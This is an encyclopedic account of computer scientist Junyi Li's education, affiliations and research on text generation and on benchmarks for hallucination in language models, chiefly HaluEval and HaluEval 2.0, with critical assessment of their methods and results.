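# Junyi Li: career and research on text generation and hallucination in language models

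## Education, posts and collaborators

Junyi Li is a computer scientist who studies how programs generate text and why some of it is false. His best-known work is HaluEval, a set of 35,000 samples that he and four colleagues published in 2023 to test whether language models can recognize false or unsupported statements. He earned doctorates at Renmin University of China in Beijing and at the Université de Montréal, then worked at the National University of Singapore. The computer science bibliography dblp now lists him at City University of Hong Kong.

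A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To write, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In their Chinese textbook *大语言模型* ("Large Language Models"), Zhao, Li and colleagues trace the technology from statistical models through neural networks to pretrained language models. Developers train a pretrained model on general text first and then adapt it to a particular task, as OpenAI did with its first GPT model in 2018. GPT-2 and GPT-3 kept the general training but used far more text and far larger networks, and models on that scale are called large language models, or LLMs. Li's papers up to about 2022 mostly concern pretrained models that need adapting to each task, and his later ones mostly concern LLMs.

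In text generation, a program produces text from an input such as a question, a set of facts or a document. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) called it "one of the most important yet challenging tasks" in their field in *Pretrained Language Models for Text Generation*. It is difficult partly because a model learns which words are likely to follow others, and a likely sentence can be false. Researchers call the resulting errors hallucinations. In Li's work, the term covers any generated content that conflicts with its source or can't be verified against known facts. If a document dates a bridge to 1932 and the model's summary gives 1923, the summary conflicts with its source. If the model adds that the architect disliked the design, and no record confirms or contradicts this, the addition is also a hallucination, even if it is true.

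Researchers compare models on such errors using a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Every model is tested on the same items, so a difference in score reflects the models rather than the choice of questions. But the scores cover only what the items test, and much of Li's later research concerns that limit.

### Doctoral study in Beijing and Montréal

Li's publications begin in 2019 with a paper on generating product reviews, written with Wayne Xin Zhao and Ji-Rong Wen of Renmin and with Yang Song. Zhao became his doctoral supervisor at Renmin's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence. His second supervisor was Jian-Yun Nie, of the department of computer science and operations research (DIRO) at the Université de Montréal. In the speaker biography on *Junyi Li*, his page on the conference-talk platform Underline, Li wrote while still a student that Nie and Zhao supervised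 him jointly and that his main interest was natural language generation, "especially based on large language models".

Li's joint supervision led to two PhDs. The author notes in *Large Language Models* by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), an English-language textbook that Li co-wrote, list a PhD from Renmin under Zhao and "a second PhD degree" from Montréal under Nie. The dblp entry *Junyi Li 0001* gives 2024 for the Renmin degree and 2025 for the Montréal degree. Neither source names a thesis, so it is unconfirmed whether Li wrote two dissertations or submitted one body of work to both universities under a formal agreement, as some joint programmes allow.

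The publication list is consistent with this account. Nie and Li first appear as co-authors in January 2022, on a longer version of the survey of text generation. Nie then co-authored most of the papers that Li led over the next two years, including HaluEval. This suggests a Montréal connection from about 2022, although co-authorship can begin well before or after a student enrolls.

The same author notes list National Scholarships in 2019 and 2021 and recognition as an outstanding graduate in 2024. They also report more than 6,500 citations on Google Scholar. That figure needs some care because it combines papers Li led with large joint works, including a survey with 22 authors that has drawn wide attention.

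### Singapore and Hong Kong

After the Renmin degree, Li became a postdoctoral researcher at the National University of Singapore's School of Computing, working with Hwee Tou Ng, a specialist in natural language processing. Their first joint paper, on getting models to cite sources for what they write, dates from December 2024, some time before Montréal awarded Li's second doctorate. The November 2025 version of their paper on hallucination in reasoning models still lists Singapore as Li's address.

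By January 10, 2026, dblp had added the Department of Data Science at City University of Hong Kong to Li's affiliations, without a job title or starting date. The textbook, published in early 2026, still lists Li as a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore, but authors write such notes months before a book appears, so the two records need not conflict.

The title page of a March 2026 paper supports the move but does not prove it. *Evoking User Memory* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a Junyi Li at City University who contributed equally with the first author, Yingyi Zhang, but the page gives no department, position or email address for Li. One of the paper's corresponding authors is Xiangyu Zhao, who is not part of the Renmin group and is a different person from Wayne Xin Zhao. According to his home page, *Xiangyu Zhao 赵翔宇*, he is an associate professor in the Department of Data Science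 and runs its Applied Machine Learning Lab. dblp's entry for Li lists the same department.

Li seems to have moved to City University around the turn of 2026, although the title page alone does not rule out that the Hong Kong author is someone else with the same name. The dblp bibliography makes this somewhat less likely. It listed the Hong Kong affiliation in January, when its list for Li contained no papers with Xiangyu Zhao, so its editors are unlikely to have inferred the affiliation from those papers. Li's position at City University is unconfirmed.

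If the paper is his, it also shows a shift from facts about the world to facts about a particular user. A personalized assistant has to find the relevant pieces of a user's past conversations before it answers. The usual method turns the question and each stored memory into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and returns the memories with vectors closest to the question's. Zhang and colleagues added a check on the first batch of results. If the average similarity is high, their system, RF-Mem, returns the batch at once. If the average is low, it searches further. If the average is in between, it searches further when the similarity scores are spread evenly, with no memory standing out. The further search sorts the retrieved memories into clusters, blends the center of each cluster with the original question, and uses the blends as new questions for a limited number of rounds.

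On simulated user histories of 32,000 tokens (word fragments), the model answered 63.5% of questions correctly with RF-Mem, compared with 59.1% with ordinary one-step retrieval and 61.3% when it received the whole history. RF-Mem used about 3,600 tokens of input per question, compared with nearly 24,700 for the whole history. Its advantage over one-step retrieval shrank as the histories grew. At a million tokens, accuracy was 45.9% with RF-Mem and 45.2% with one-step retrieval, a statistically significant difference that few users would notice.

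Li has no known interviews or policy statements on AI safety, and the eight talks on Underline are all paper presentations, so his views on the subject have to be inferred from his research.

### Collaborators

Nearly all of this research comes from one group. In June 2026, dblp's page *Junyi Li 0001* listed 39 conference and journal papers by Li from 2019 through 2025. Wayne Xin Zhao co-authored 35 of them, and Ng co-authored the other four. The overlap is easy to miss because Zhao's name can differ between versions of the same paper. The HaluEval preprint, for example, lists "Wayne Xin Zhao", while the conference version lists "Xin Zhao".

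Zhao, a professor at the Gaoling School, leads the group that releases code and data for its shared tools and individual studies under the name RUCAIBox. Li was first author of TextBox, a 2021 software library for text generation, and a co-author of LLMBox, a 2024 library for large language models. The Chinese textbook carries the group's copyright and lists Li as second author, after Zhao. He is third author of the 2026 English book, after Zhao and Kun Zhou, who also received a PhD from Renmin in 2024. According to the publisher, AI produced the first translation for the English book, and people then revised the whole text.

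Ji-Rong Wen, the school's executive dean, is on 30 of the 39 papers, usually as the last author. That position customarily goes to a senior member of the team and doesn't show how much he contributed to any single experiment. Wen spent 14 years at Microsoft Research Asia, where he managed the group on web search and mining, and joined Renmin in 2013. He is credited on work across the whole school, including YuLan, an open-source language model from 2024 on which Li was one of dozens of authors.

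Li's closest student collaborator in the earlier years was Tianyi Tang, who took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Renmin under Zhao. They co-wrote 16 of the 39 papers, all from 2021 to 2024 and most on text generation: surveys, software, and methods for adapting pretrained models to new tasks. Li was first author of some, such as the survey and TextBox, and Tang of others, such as TextBox 2.0. Zhao and colleagues say Tang now works at Alibaba, on the team that develops the Qwen language models.

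Xiaoxue Cheng has worked with Li mainly on hallucination. Cheng was second author of HaluEval and a co-author of its 2024 successor, then led two studies with Li. In one, they trained small models to detect hallucinations using outside tools, so that detection would not depend on large commercial systems such as GPT-4. In the other, they tried to reduce hallucination by combining fast and slow reasoning.

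Li's four papers with Ng are separate from the Renmin work and all appeared at conferences in 2025. Li led two of them, the study of citation and the paper on reasoning models, which introduced FSPO, a training method that scores each sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence. Qian Lin led a third, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and Muhammad Reza Qorib led the fourth, on models' command of several languages. The first three examine whether current evidence from outside the model supports an answer, a concern Li brought from Beijing. After moving to Singapore, Li continued to publish with Zhao's group through 2025 and into 2026.

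Li's most widely read publication is *A Survey of Large Language Models*, which Zhao led. It appeared as a preprint in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, with Zhou second, Li third and Tang fourth among 22 authors. The journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published it in 2026 with one more author and the same first four. Li's position suggests that he did a substantial share of the work, but it does not show which parts he wrote. The survey is better evidence of his standing in the group than of his own ideas, which are easier to find in his first-author papers.

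### Other researchers named Junyi Li

Junyi Li is a common name, and several people who have it work on artificial intelligence. dblp puts the number 0001 in the title of this Li's page to distinguish this Li from others at the University of Maryland, Qualcomm, Harbin Institute of Technology (which has two, one of them at its Shenzhen campus) and the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The Li in Guangzhou is in an AI department and works not far from Hong Kong, so neither field nor region is enough to tell them apart.

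dblp keeps papers that nobody has sorted yet on a general page for the name, where studies of radar images and aggressive driving appear with work on language models. At least one paper there, the conference version of LongReD, almost certainly belongs to the Renmin Li, because his own page lists the preprint with the same co-authors. LongReD is a 2025 method for keeping models good at short texts after training on long ones. Within natural language processing, a search by name alone also returns HaluEval alongside entries by a Junyi Li who took part in several shared competitions in 2019 and 2020, on tasks such as spotting offensive language and extracting relations from biological texts. dblp does not list those entries on the Renmin Li's page, and they share neither his subject nor his usual co-authors.

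The list may also credit Li with other people's papers, and those mistakes are harder to spot. By June 2026 *Junyi Li 0001* included three new preprints on phone-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a smartphone for a person. One is about whether such agents respect privacy, another is about whether agents that seem safe are merely incapable of doing harm, and the third describes simulated environments for them. If Li worked on these, his research now extends from false statements to the safety of what AI systems do. But almost all of the co-authors are new to his list. The main link is Wen, one of 24 authors on the third preprint, which is weak evidence that Li worked on all three. A 2026 journal article on classifying the nodes of a network is doubtful for the same reason, since only one of its other eight authors, Zhiqiang Zhang, appears elsewhere on the list. These papers are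 best left out of an account of Li's work until a title page connects them with Renmin, Singapore or City University.

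## Research on text generation, 2019 to 2023

Before 2023, Li mostly built systems that each did one writing task, such as reviewing a product or summarizing a news story. Large language models have since made most of these systems obsolete, because a single model can now do all of those tasks from a plain instruction. The papers are still useful as history because they show that Li first judged generated text by how closely it resembled human writing, and only gradually began to judge it by whether it was true.

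### Planning a review before writing it

The first of these systems took a user, a product and a rating, and wrote a review that the user might have written. Programs at the time chose one word after another without a plan, and their reviews tended to be short and repetitive. In *Generating Long and Informative Reviews with Aspect-Aware Coarse-to-Fine Decoding*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019) split the task into three steps.

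The system first picks a sequence of aspects, or topics, one for each sentence, such as sound, price or service. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, had found these aspects in existing reviews without human labels. For each aspect, the system then writes a sketch of the sentence that keeps common words and phrases and marks the other words only by part of speech, as in "the [noun] are pretty well". Finally, it fills the slots, favoring words typical of the aspect. For sound, "vocals" might fill the noun slot.

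The model multiplies three probabilities: the probability of the aspects given the user, product and rating, the probability of the sketches given the aspects, and the probability of the words given both. Each step is easier than predicting a whole review at once. But when the model writes a new review, it works from its own predicted aspects and sketches, so an early mistake can spoil the later steps.

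Li and colleagues compared the system with six others on reviews from Amazon, Yelp and the beer site RateBeer, and it scored best on every measure of overall quality. On Amazon, its BLEU-1 score, which reflects how many of the generated words also occur in the real review, was 28.2, compared with 26.6 for the best rival. Removing the sketches lowered this score more (to just under 26) than removing the aspects did (to 27.9). Two people rated 200 sets of reviews for fluency on a five-point scale, giving the system an average of 3.54, the best rival 3.29 and the real reviews 4.01.

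The paper shows gains on its chosen tests, but none of them measured whether a review was true. In one real Yelp review, a customer complained about bland oxtail. Given the same customer, restaurant and rating, the system wrote "i had the falafel wrap and it was very bland". The sentence is fluent, and "bland" raises its score because the word also appears in the real review. But the system made up the meal, which would count as a hallucination in Li's later work.

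Li's next systems gave the generator facts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. *Knowledge-Enhanced Personalized Review Generation with Capsule Graph Neural Network* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) added such a graph to a review generator. *Knowledge-based Review Generation by Coherence Enhanced Text Planning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) also used the graph to plan the review, choosing a small piece of it for each sentence and arranging the pieces so that the sentences fitted together. *Few-shot Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation with Pretrained Language Models* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) adapted a pretrained model to describe the facts in a graph after training on only a few examples.

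### Writing all the words at once

By 2022, pretrained models such as BART wrote fluently but slowly, because each token had to wait for all the earlier ones. For an input x and a three-token output, such a model computes

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x).

A parallel model, which researchers call non-autoregressive, drops the links between the tokens and computes

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x) × P(y₃ | x).

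A parallel model can write every token in the same pass, which saves a lot of time, but the choice at one position cannot depend on the choice at another. If a sentence could name either New York or Los Angeles, the model may write "New Angeles". It may also repeat a word several times in a row.

*ELMER* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) restored some of the links between words while still generating them in parallel. Each layer of a language model revises a list of numbers for every position in the text, and most parallel models turn these numbers into words only after the last layer. The part of ELMER that writes text has six layers, and it can produce a word after any of them. At each layer, the model calculates the entropy of its prediction, which measures how widely the probability is spread over possible words. If the entropy is below a threshold, the model fixes the word at that position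 and copies its numbers unchanged to the later layers. Positions that are still open can then draw on the fixed word, whether it is to their left or right, so a difficult word can depend on easy words, such as "the" or "have", that were fixed at earlier layers.

This is the "hard" version of early exit. In the "soft" version, the model predicts a word at every layer and passes the prediction to the next layer, which can revise it. The soft version had better quality scores on all three test tasks and was slightly faster. That suggests ELMER's speed comes mainly from generating words in parallel and little from skipping layers.

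Before adapting the model to particular tasks, Li and colleagues trained it to restore damaged passages from Wikipedia and books, with each token exiting at a randomly chosen layer. This exposed the model to many different patterns of dependence between words. A 20-token sentence and six layers allow 6²⁰ combinations, or almost four quadrillion, so they sampled ten for each passage. The training raised the soft version's score on news summaries from 24.0 to 29.9 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

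The table compares the soft version with BART and BANG, an earlier parallel model. Higher scores mean more overlap with human-written text.

| Task and measure | ELMER | BART | BANG | Time per text, ELMER and BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, ROUGE-L | 29.9 | 30.6 | 27.4 | 12 ms and 185 ms |
| Writing questions, ROUGE-L | 40.2 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 12 ms and 114 ms |
| Chat replies, BLEU-1 | 31.5 | 47.6 | 31.1 | 12 ms and 106 ms |

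ELMER was 9 to 16 times as fast as BART and nearly matched it on news summaries. It did much worse than BART on chat replies, although its replies were far more varied. On question generation, BANG beat ELMER by ROUGE-L but trailed it on two other measures. Li and colleagues took most of the rival results from earlier papers, so the small differences in speed among parallel models are less reliable than the large gap with BART.

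Linking the words made the news summaries more fluent but hardly more accurate, according to three human raters. They gave ELMER 3.99 out of 5 for fluency, close to BART's 4.11 and well above BANG's 3.42. For accuracy, they gave it 3.49, barely above BANG's 3.46 and below BART's 3.64.

ELMER still produced ungrammatical repetitions such as "on on on", which Li and colleagues called hallucination. Li later used the word differently. The human-written texts in the three tasks averaged only 12 to 21 tokens, so the results may not carry over to longer writing. Li returned to the question of speed in 2025, co-authoring a preprint, listed by dblp, on how researchers measure the efficiency of diffusion language models, which can also generate many tokens at once.

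### Surveys and software

Li's two surveys of text generation with pretrained models organize the research differently. In the first, published in 2021, Li and colleagues sorted studies by the type of input, the desired properties of the output and how researchers adapt a model to a task. The input can be plain text, structured data such as a table, or multimedia such as images and speech. The output should be relevant and faithful to the input and, in tasks such as translation, keep the input's ideas in the same order.

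The longer survey, *Pre-trained Language Models for Text Generation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022), covers the steps of building a system, from representing the input to designing the model and training it to produce text with the desired properties. *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2024.

Both surveys describe faithful text as text that adheres to its input, and say that faithfulness sometimes also means agreement with facts about the world. Li's later definition of hallucination has two corresponding parts: conflict with a source and lack of support from known facts. The longer survey lists factuality among the harder properties to achieve, but its main section on automatic evaluation covers only four kinds of measure: word overlap with a human-written text, variety, similarity of meaning and probability. None of these checks a statement against evidence, although the survey briefly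 mentions separate work on measuring the factuality of summaries. Neither survey tests methods itself, so neither can settle which work best.

Comparing methods also took a lot of work, because researchers often had to rebuild rival systems first. In *TextBox*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) combined 21 models and nine datasets in one free software library with shared scoring. Users could run an experiment with one command naming a model and a dataset, or add a new model by writing three functions.

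The library also made it easy to change one part of a system while keeping the rest fixed. In a test of German-to-English translation, the same model scored 14.2, 17.4 or 18.5 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap in four-word phrases, depending only on the rule for choosing words from its predicted probabilities. Without a shared setup, a researcher could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the model. In *TextBox 2.0* (2022), Tang, Li and colleagues shifted the focus to pretrained models and expanded the library to 45 models and 83 datasets. Such software makes results easier to reproduce and compare, but it does not show that any new method is better.

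### Searching the web when unsure

In May 2023, the same month as the HaluEval preprint, Li, Tang and colleagues published *The Web Can Be Your Oyster for Improving Large Language Models*. A model's built-in knowledge stops with its training data, and they argued that outdated or incomplete knowledge may lead to answers that look plausible but are false. Their model, UniWeb, can search Google before it answers.

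Web pages contain errors and irrelevant material, so UniWeb searches the web only when its confidence is low. It generates 200 answers to each question and estimates their entropy, the average of −log P(answer | question). If the model keeps generating the same answer with high probability, the entropy is low and UniWeb answers without searching. If the entropy is above 4.0, it sends the question to Google word for word. It then picks the five most relevant paragraphs from each page and keeps the passages that result in high confidence in its answer. The check takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate all 200 answers before any search.

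Li and colleagues trained UniWeb on 16 tasks together, and it had the best score on 11 of them. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it answered 54.4% correctly, compared with 49.9% for the best rival and 28.5% for T5, a pretrained model without search. For this and seven other tasks designed around Wikipedia, the researchers restricted Google to Wikipedia pages, so the gains there can't come from searching the wider web. They more likely come from Google's ranking of pages, newer versions of those pages and the joint training, which the rivals did not have.

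The other eight tasks test common sense and inference, and on these UniWeb could search the open web. It led on five of them, by at most about 2.5 percentage points. On questions about social situations, T5 did slightly better without any search. The confidence check seemed useful, since accuracy on questions about everyday physical tasks fell from 79.8% to 76.8% without it.

The clearest evidence that old information causes errors comes from a much smaller test of about 30 news questions from one week in December 2022. An earlier system called RAG answered 10% correctly when it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia and 63.3% when it used Google to find news articles. The search method also changed, so the age of the material may not explain the whole difference. UniWeb answered 66.7% correctly, about one question more than RAG with Google.

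One question asked which teams would play for third place in the 2022 World Cup. The model named the Netherlands and Brazil when given a Wikipedia passage about the 2014 tournament, and France and Belgium when given a web page about 2018. It gave the right answer, Croatia and Morocco, only when given a current news story. Both wrong answers repeated teams from the outdated passages, so better writing by the model would not have prevented them.

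Entropy does not always show when a model needs to search. Li and colleagues found that entropy was lower on average for questions that UniWeb answered correctly, but it can also be low when a model is consistently wrong. If the training data name an official who has since left office, all 200 answers may give the old name, in which case the model will not search.

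## Benchmarks that measure hallucination

Language models can produce false text that sounds confident, so researchers have to check it against known facts. Li led the work on two benchmarks for this. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize false text, and HaluEval 2.0 measures how often a model writes it.

### Making HaluEval

A recognition test needs many plausible false statements, and Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write them for *HaluEval*. They took 10,000 correct examples from each of three existing datasets, one of questions about Wikipedia articles, one of conversations based on a knowledge graph, and one of news summaries. ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each answer, reply or summary, one after receiving the whole instruction at once and the other after receiving it in parts over a conversation. It then picked the more plausible version, which gave 30,000 false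 samples, each with a correct counterpart.

The instruction for questions included a worked example about a scenic road in Kentucky. The question is which U.S. highway leads to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60. The false one is U.S. Highway 70, which differs by one digit, so the wording doesn't reveal the error. ChatGPT could also misread the question, answer too broadly or too narrowly, or draw a conclusion the source did not support.

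In the test, a model is given either the correct or the false version, chosen at random, and has to identify whether it contains a hallucination. For questions, the model gets no supporting passage, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

The other 5,000 samples are ChatGPT's replies to general requests. Three human labelers read each reply, searched for evidence and marked anything unverifiable, false or irrelevant, and the majority decided each label. Their agreement was 0.811 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when everyone agrees. When asked for the oldest photo of a cat, ChatGPT described an 1840 picture called "Cat with Blue Ribbon", which the labelers marked as a hallucination.

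Li and colleagues had ChatGPT answer each of 52,000 requests three times and kept the 5,000 requests with the least similar replies, because disagreement among replies is a sign of hallucination. Of the 5,000 replies examined, 977 (19.5%) were found to contain hallucinations. The abstract presents this figure as a finding about ChatGPT, but it applies only to the selected requests, and the rate for all 52,000 was probably lower.

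### Scores of the 2023 models

ChatGPT correctly judged 62.59% of the question-answering samples and 58.53% of the summaries, where guessing would give about 50%. Claude 2 was the best model on questions, at 69.78%. Alpaca, a small open model, scored 6.68%, so far below chance that it probably often failed to give a usable yes-or-no answer.

Li and colleagues then tried to help ChatGPT by giving it facts from Wikipedia, asking it to write out its reasoning, or showing it the correct and false versions together.

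| ChatGPT's accuracy (%) | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 | 86.22 |
| Retrieved facts | 76.83 | 73.80 | – | 90.73 |
| Written reasoning | 59.58 | 71.39 | 61.21 | 86.50 |
| Both versions shown | 49.19 | 68.67 | 49.46 | – |

Retrieved facts helped most on questions, which is unsurprising because the questions came from Wikipedia. The abstract's claim that reasoning steps also help models recognize hallucinations is true only for summaries. Reasoning lowered accuracy on questions and dialogue and barely changed it on general requests.

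ChatGPT's score for general requests is 86.22% in this comparison but 79.44% in the paper's main table, and the paper does not explain the difference. Since 80.5% of the replies contained no hallucination, a program that always answered "no" would score 80.5%, which is between ChatGPT's two scores. Two older OpenAI models scored 80.40% and 80.42%, almost the same as that program, while Llama 2 and Vicuna scored about 20%, close to the result of always answering "yes". Much of this column may reflect a model's tendency to give one answer.

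The paper's breakdown of ChatGPT's mistakes is also unreliable. It lists 3,106 missed hallucinations of one type in the summaries, but an appendix gives only 2,614 samples of that type.

Li and colleagues acknowledged that the quality of the false samples depended on how well ChatGPT followed a complicated instruction, and that the samples still needed quality control. They also noted that the benchmark does not show why hallucinations occur. They considered hallucination a risk in deploying language models, and warned that people could misuse the benchmark's convincing falsehoods. Their remedy was to "monitor and regulate" the benchmark's spread and use, but they did not say who would do this.

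### HaluEval 2.0

Li and colleagues next studied the causes of hallucination in *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen et al., 2024), published at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in August 2024. They built HaluEval 2.0 from 8,770 questions: 1,535 in biomedicine, 1,125 in finance, 1,409 in science, 1,701 in education and 3,000 on open topics. They again favored questions to which ChatGPT gave inconsistent replies. According to the contribution notes, Li led the project and was responsible for the definitions, the detection method and most of the writing.

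Here the model under test writes its own answer, and GPT-4 checks it. GPT-4 first extracts the factual statements, or reports that there are none, as when a model declines to answer. It then reads the statements together, since one may give context for another, and labels each true, false or unknown. Only statements labeled false count as hallucinations. The study also classes unverifiable claims, such as an invented book title, as hallucinations, but they are not counted if GPT-4 labels them unknown.

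Two rates summarize the results. The macro hallucination rate (MaHR) is the share of answers with at least one false statement. The micro rate (MiHR) is the average share of false statements per answer:

MaHR = (answers with a false statement) / n

MiHR = (1/n) × Σ (false statements in answer i / all statements in answer i)

If a model gives two answers, one with one false statement out of four and one with no errors, the macro rate is 50% and the micro rate is 12.5%.

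To test the detector, people labeled ChatGPT's answers to 1,000 of the questions. GPT-4's verdicts matched theirs in 91.5% to 94.7% of cases, depending on the domain. That is good agreement, but it was measured only on ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4 also judged answers without looking anything up, so it could miss factual errors that it shared with the model under test.

On the full benchmark, 14.7% of ChatGPT's biomedical answers and 47.2% of its open-topic answers contained a false statement. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the figures were 58.7% and 81.0%. Claude 2 had the lowest rate on open topics, but it refused so many of those questions that its rate means little.

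Li and colleagues cautioned that these rates may be well above those in ordinary use. In their data, the rates depended heavily on the choice of questions. They ran most of their later experiments on the 1,000 questions that people had labeled, a subset also chosen by how similar ChatGPT's replies were. On that subset, ChatGPT's macro rate in biomedicine was 48.8%, more than three times its rate on the full set.

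### Where the errors came from

The study looked for causes of hallucination at each stage of building and using a model. To test the effect of the amount of training text, Li and colleagues compared 11 saved versions of Baichuan 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on about 0.2 to 2.4 trillion tokens. With more training, scores on general benchmarks improved, but the hallucination rate rose and fell without a steady trend. A later benchmark paper, *HalluLens* (2025), summarizes this part of the study as showing fewer hallucinations with more training text, a stronger claim than the data support.

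They also concluded that training on specialized text greatly reduces hallucination in that field. Galactica, a model trained largely on scientific text, had a lower macro hallucination rate on science questions (41.7%) than GPT-NeoX (47.0%). But Falcon, a larger model trained mostly on web pages, had a lower rate than both (36.8%). The three models differ in size and in how their developers cleaned the data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scientific text.

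Li and colleagues ranked 5,000 subjects by how often they appear in Wikipedia and asked ChatGPT and Llama 2 to describe a sample of them. Both models made the fewest errors on the most common tenth. This fits the idea that models learn poorly about subjects that are rare in their training data, although Wikipedia is only a stand-in for that data.

A small LLaMA model trained to follow instructions had a macro rate of 63.6% on open topics with the original training set, and 43.0% when Li and colleagues removed the easiest and hardest instructions. Sampling from several likely words, instead of always taking the most likely one, raised Llama 2's macro rate in biomedicine from 69.1% to 79.7% but lowered it in education from 71.5% to 61.5%. Compressing the same model to 4-bit numbers to save memory raised its rate in both fields.

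An early mistake can lead to another. When the researchers changed a word near the start of one of ChatGPT's correct sentences, ChatGPT often finished the sentence as before, which made the statement false. They gave only a few examples, which illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

### What reduced them

Retrieval worked best overall. When Li and colleagues gave the models short extracts from the top two results of a Bing search, the macro rate fell for all five models in every domain. The table compares retrieval with some of the other methods.

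| Model and change | Domain | Macro rate (%) | Micro rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, search results | Biomedicine | 48.8 → 24.0 | 14.0 → 12.2 |
| ChatGPT, search results | Finance | 46.8 → 38.9 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| ChatGPT, examples it wrote itself | Open topics | 59.8 → 29.2 | 17.9 → 18.1 |
| Alpaca, reinforcement learning | Open topics | 65.3 → 55.3 | 29.0 → 25.0 |
| Llama 2 (7B), chain of thought | Biomedicine | 69.1 → 77.8 | 26.7 → 30.3 |

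The two rates sometimes disagree, most likely because answers vary in length. If each statement has a 10% chance of being false, an answer with three statements has a 27% chance of containing an error, and an answer with ten has a 65% chance. A method can therefore halve the macro rate by making answers shorter, without making any statement more reliable. This may have happened when ChatGPT received examples it had written itself. Li and colleagues noticed the same effect when comparing models, some of which wrote shorter answers with fewer facts.

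Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning may be adaptation to GPT-4's judgment, because GPT-4 found and rewrote the errors in the training answers and also graded the final test. The improvement was also uneven. In science, Alpaca's macro rate fell only from 48.0% to 47.0%.

Asking a model to review its own answer helped only the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters. The two smaller ones often replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Chain of thought generally helped ChatGPT but made Llama 2 (7B) worse in most domains. Li and colleagues presented this as a test of existing methods and proposed no new remedy. They said limited computing power and undisclosed training details had restricted their work on the training stages.

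### A smaller detector with tools

In *Small Agent Can Also Rock!*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of Baichuan 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to detect hallucinations in place of GPT-4. Their system, HaluAgent, splits an answer into sentences, picks a tool to check each one, and then reviews the findings together. In one example, an answer gave the sum of 3, 0.5 and 1.5 hours as 4 instead of 5. GPT-4 accepted the sum, but HaluAgent used a calculator and caught the error.

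HaluAgent was trained on 2,017 records of GPT-4 detecting hallucinations correctly. After training, the larger model's accuracy rose from 60% to 71% on HaluEval questions and from 43% to 79% on HaluEval 2.0. GPT-4 scored 62% and 63% without tools but about 78% and 86% with them, so the tools account for much of the gain. Each test had only about 100 items, so small differences are unreliable. HaluAgent also still depends partly on GPT-4, which one of its tools uses to check whether an answer is relevant and consistent.

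### Real requests and flawed samples

Both benchmarks draw mainly on research datasets, and Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) argued in *HaluEval-Wild* that such tests miss the complexity of real conversations. HaluEval's general requests only partly address this objection, since a language model generated most of them. Zhu and colleagues instead took 500 difficult requests from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Some were for information the model could not have, such as live news, and others were confused or contained false assumptions.

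GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated on 18.64% of these requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 35.47%. Alpaca's rate was 99.20%, but it was bound to be high because Zhu and colleagues had discarded requests that Alpaca handled without hallucinating. They also acknowledged that their hard requests may not represent everyday use. Their benchmark uses more realistic requests than Li's, but neither can measure a model's general hallucination rate.

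A more damaging criticism is that HaluEval's false answers are easier to detect than errors that models make without being told to. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to detect the false answers. It reached an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval questions. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers that are flagged, and 1 is perfect. The same method scored only 0.671 and 0.663 on two collections of errors that models had made without being told to.

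Longer source documents could explain part of that gap, but the small model still scored only 0.725 on the shortest documents in the second collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no special training for the task, scored 0.825 on HaluEval, far behind the small model, but 0.694 on the second collection, slightly ahead. The small model had probably learned to recognize the kind of falsehoods ChatGPT writes when instructed to. Chen and colleagues also pointed out that some labels may be wrong, because ChatGPT may have failed to write a false answer when told to, and a sample labeled correct may contain an error.

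Length is one possible clue that an answer is false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that false answers tend to be longer than correct ones in HaluEval and other datasets. Li and colleagues had told ChatGPT to add no more than about five words, but five extra words make an answer much longer when the correct one is a single name.

Other samples are hard to label. *HalluSAE* (2026) started with 1,876 samples from HaluEval and removed 76 (about 4%) as ambiguous. Some gave a number without a unit, and others named a country where the reference named a city. The selection was small, so 4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark.

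Labels also depend on how hallucination is defined. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examined automatic labels on other question-answering data and found that judges looking for strict agreement with a reference often marked correct answers as hallucinations. Most judges made this mistake less often when asked whether the answer was factually correct. HaluEval mixes the two standards, since some of the summaries it counts as false are true but unsupported by the news story.

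Researchers still use HaluEval widely. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, includes it and reports the percentage of samples that a model classifies correctly. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 21,000 HaluEval samples to train a detector and 4,500 to test it, so the detector could score well by relying on the stylistic clues that Chen and colleagues found. *CHORD* (2026) avoids some of that risk by having models write their own answers from HaluEval's passages and using the prepared false answers only in grading.

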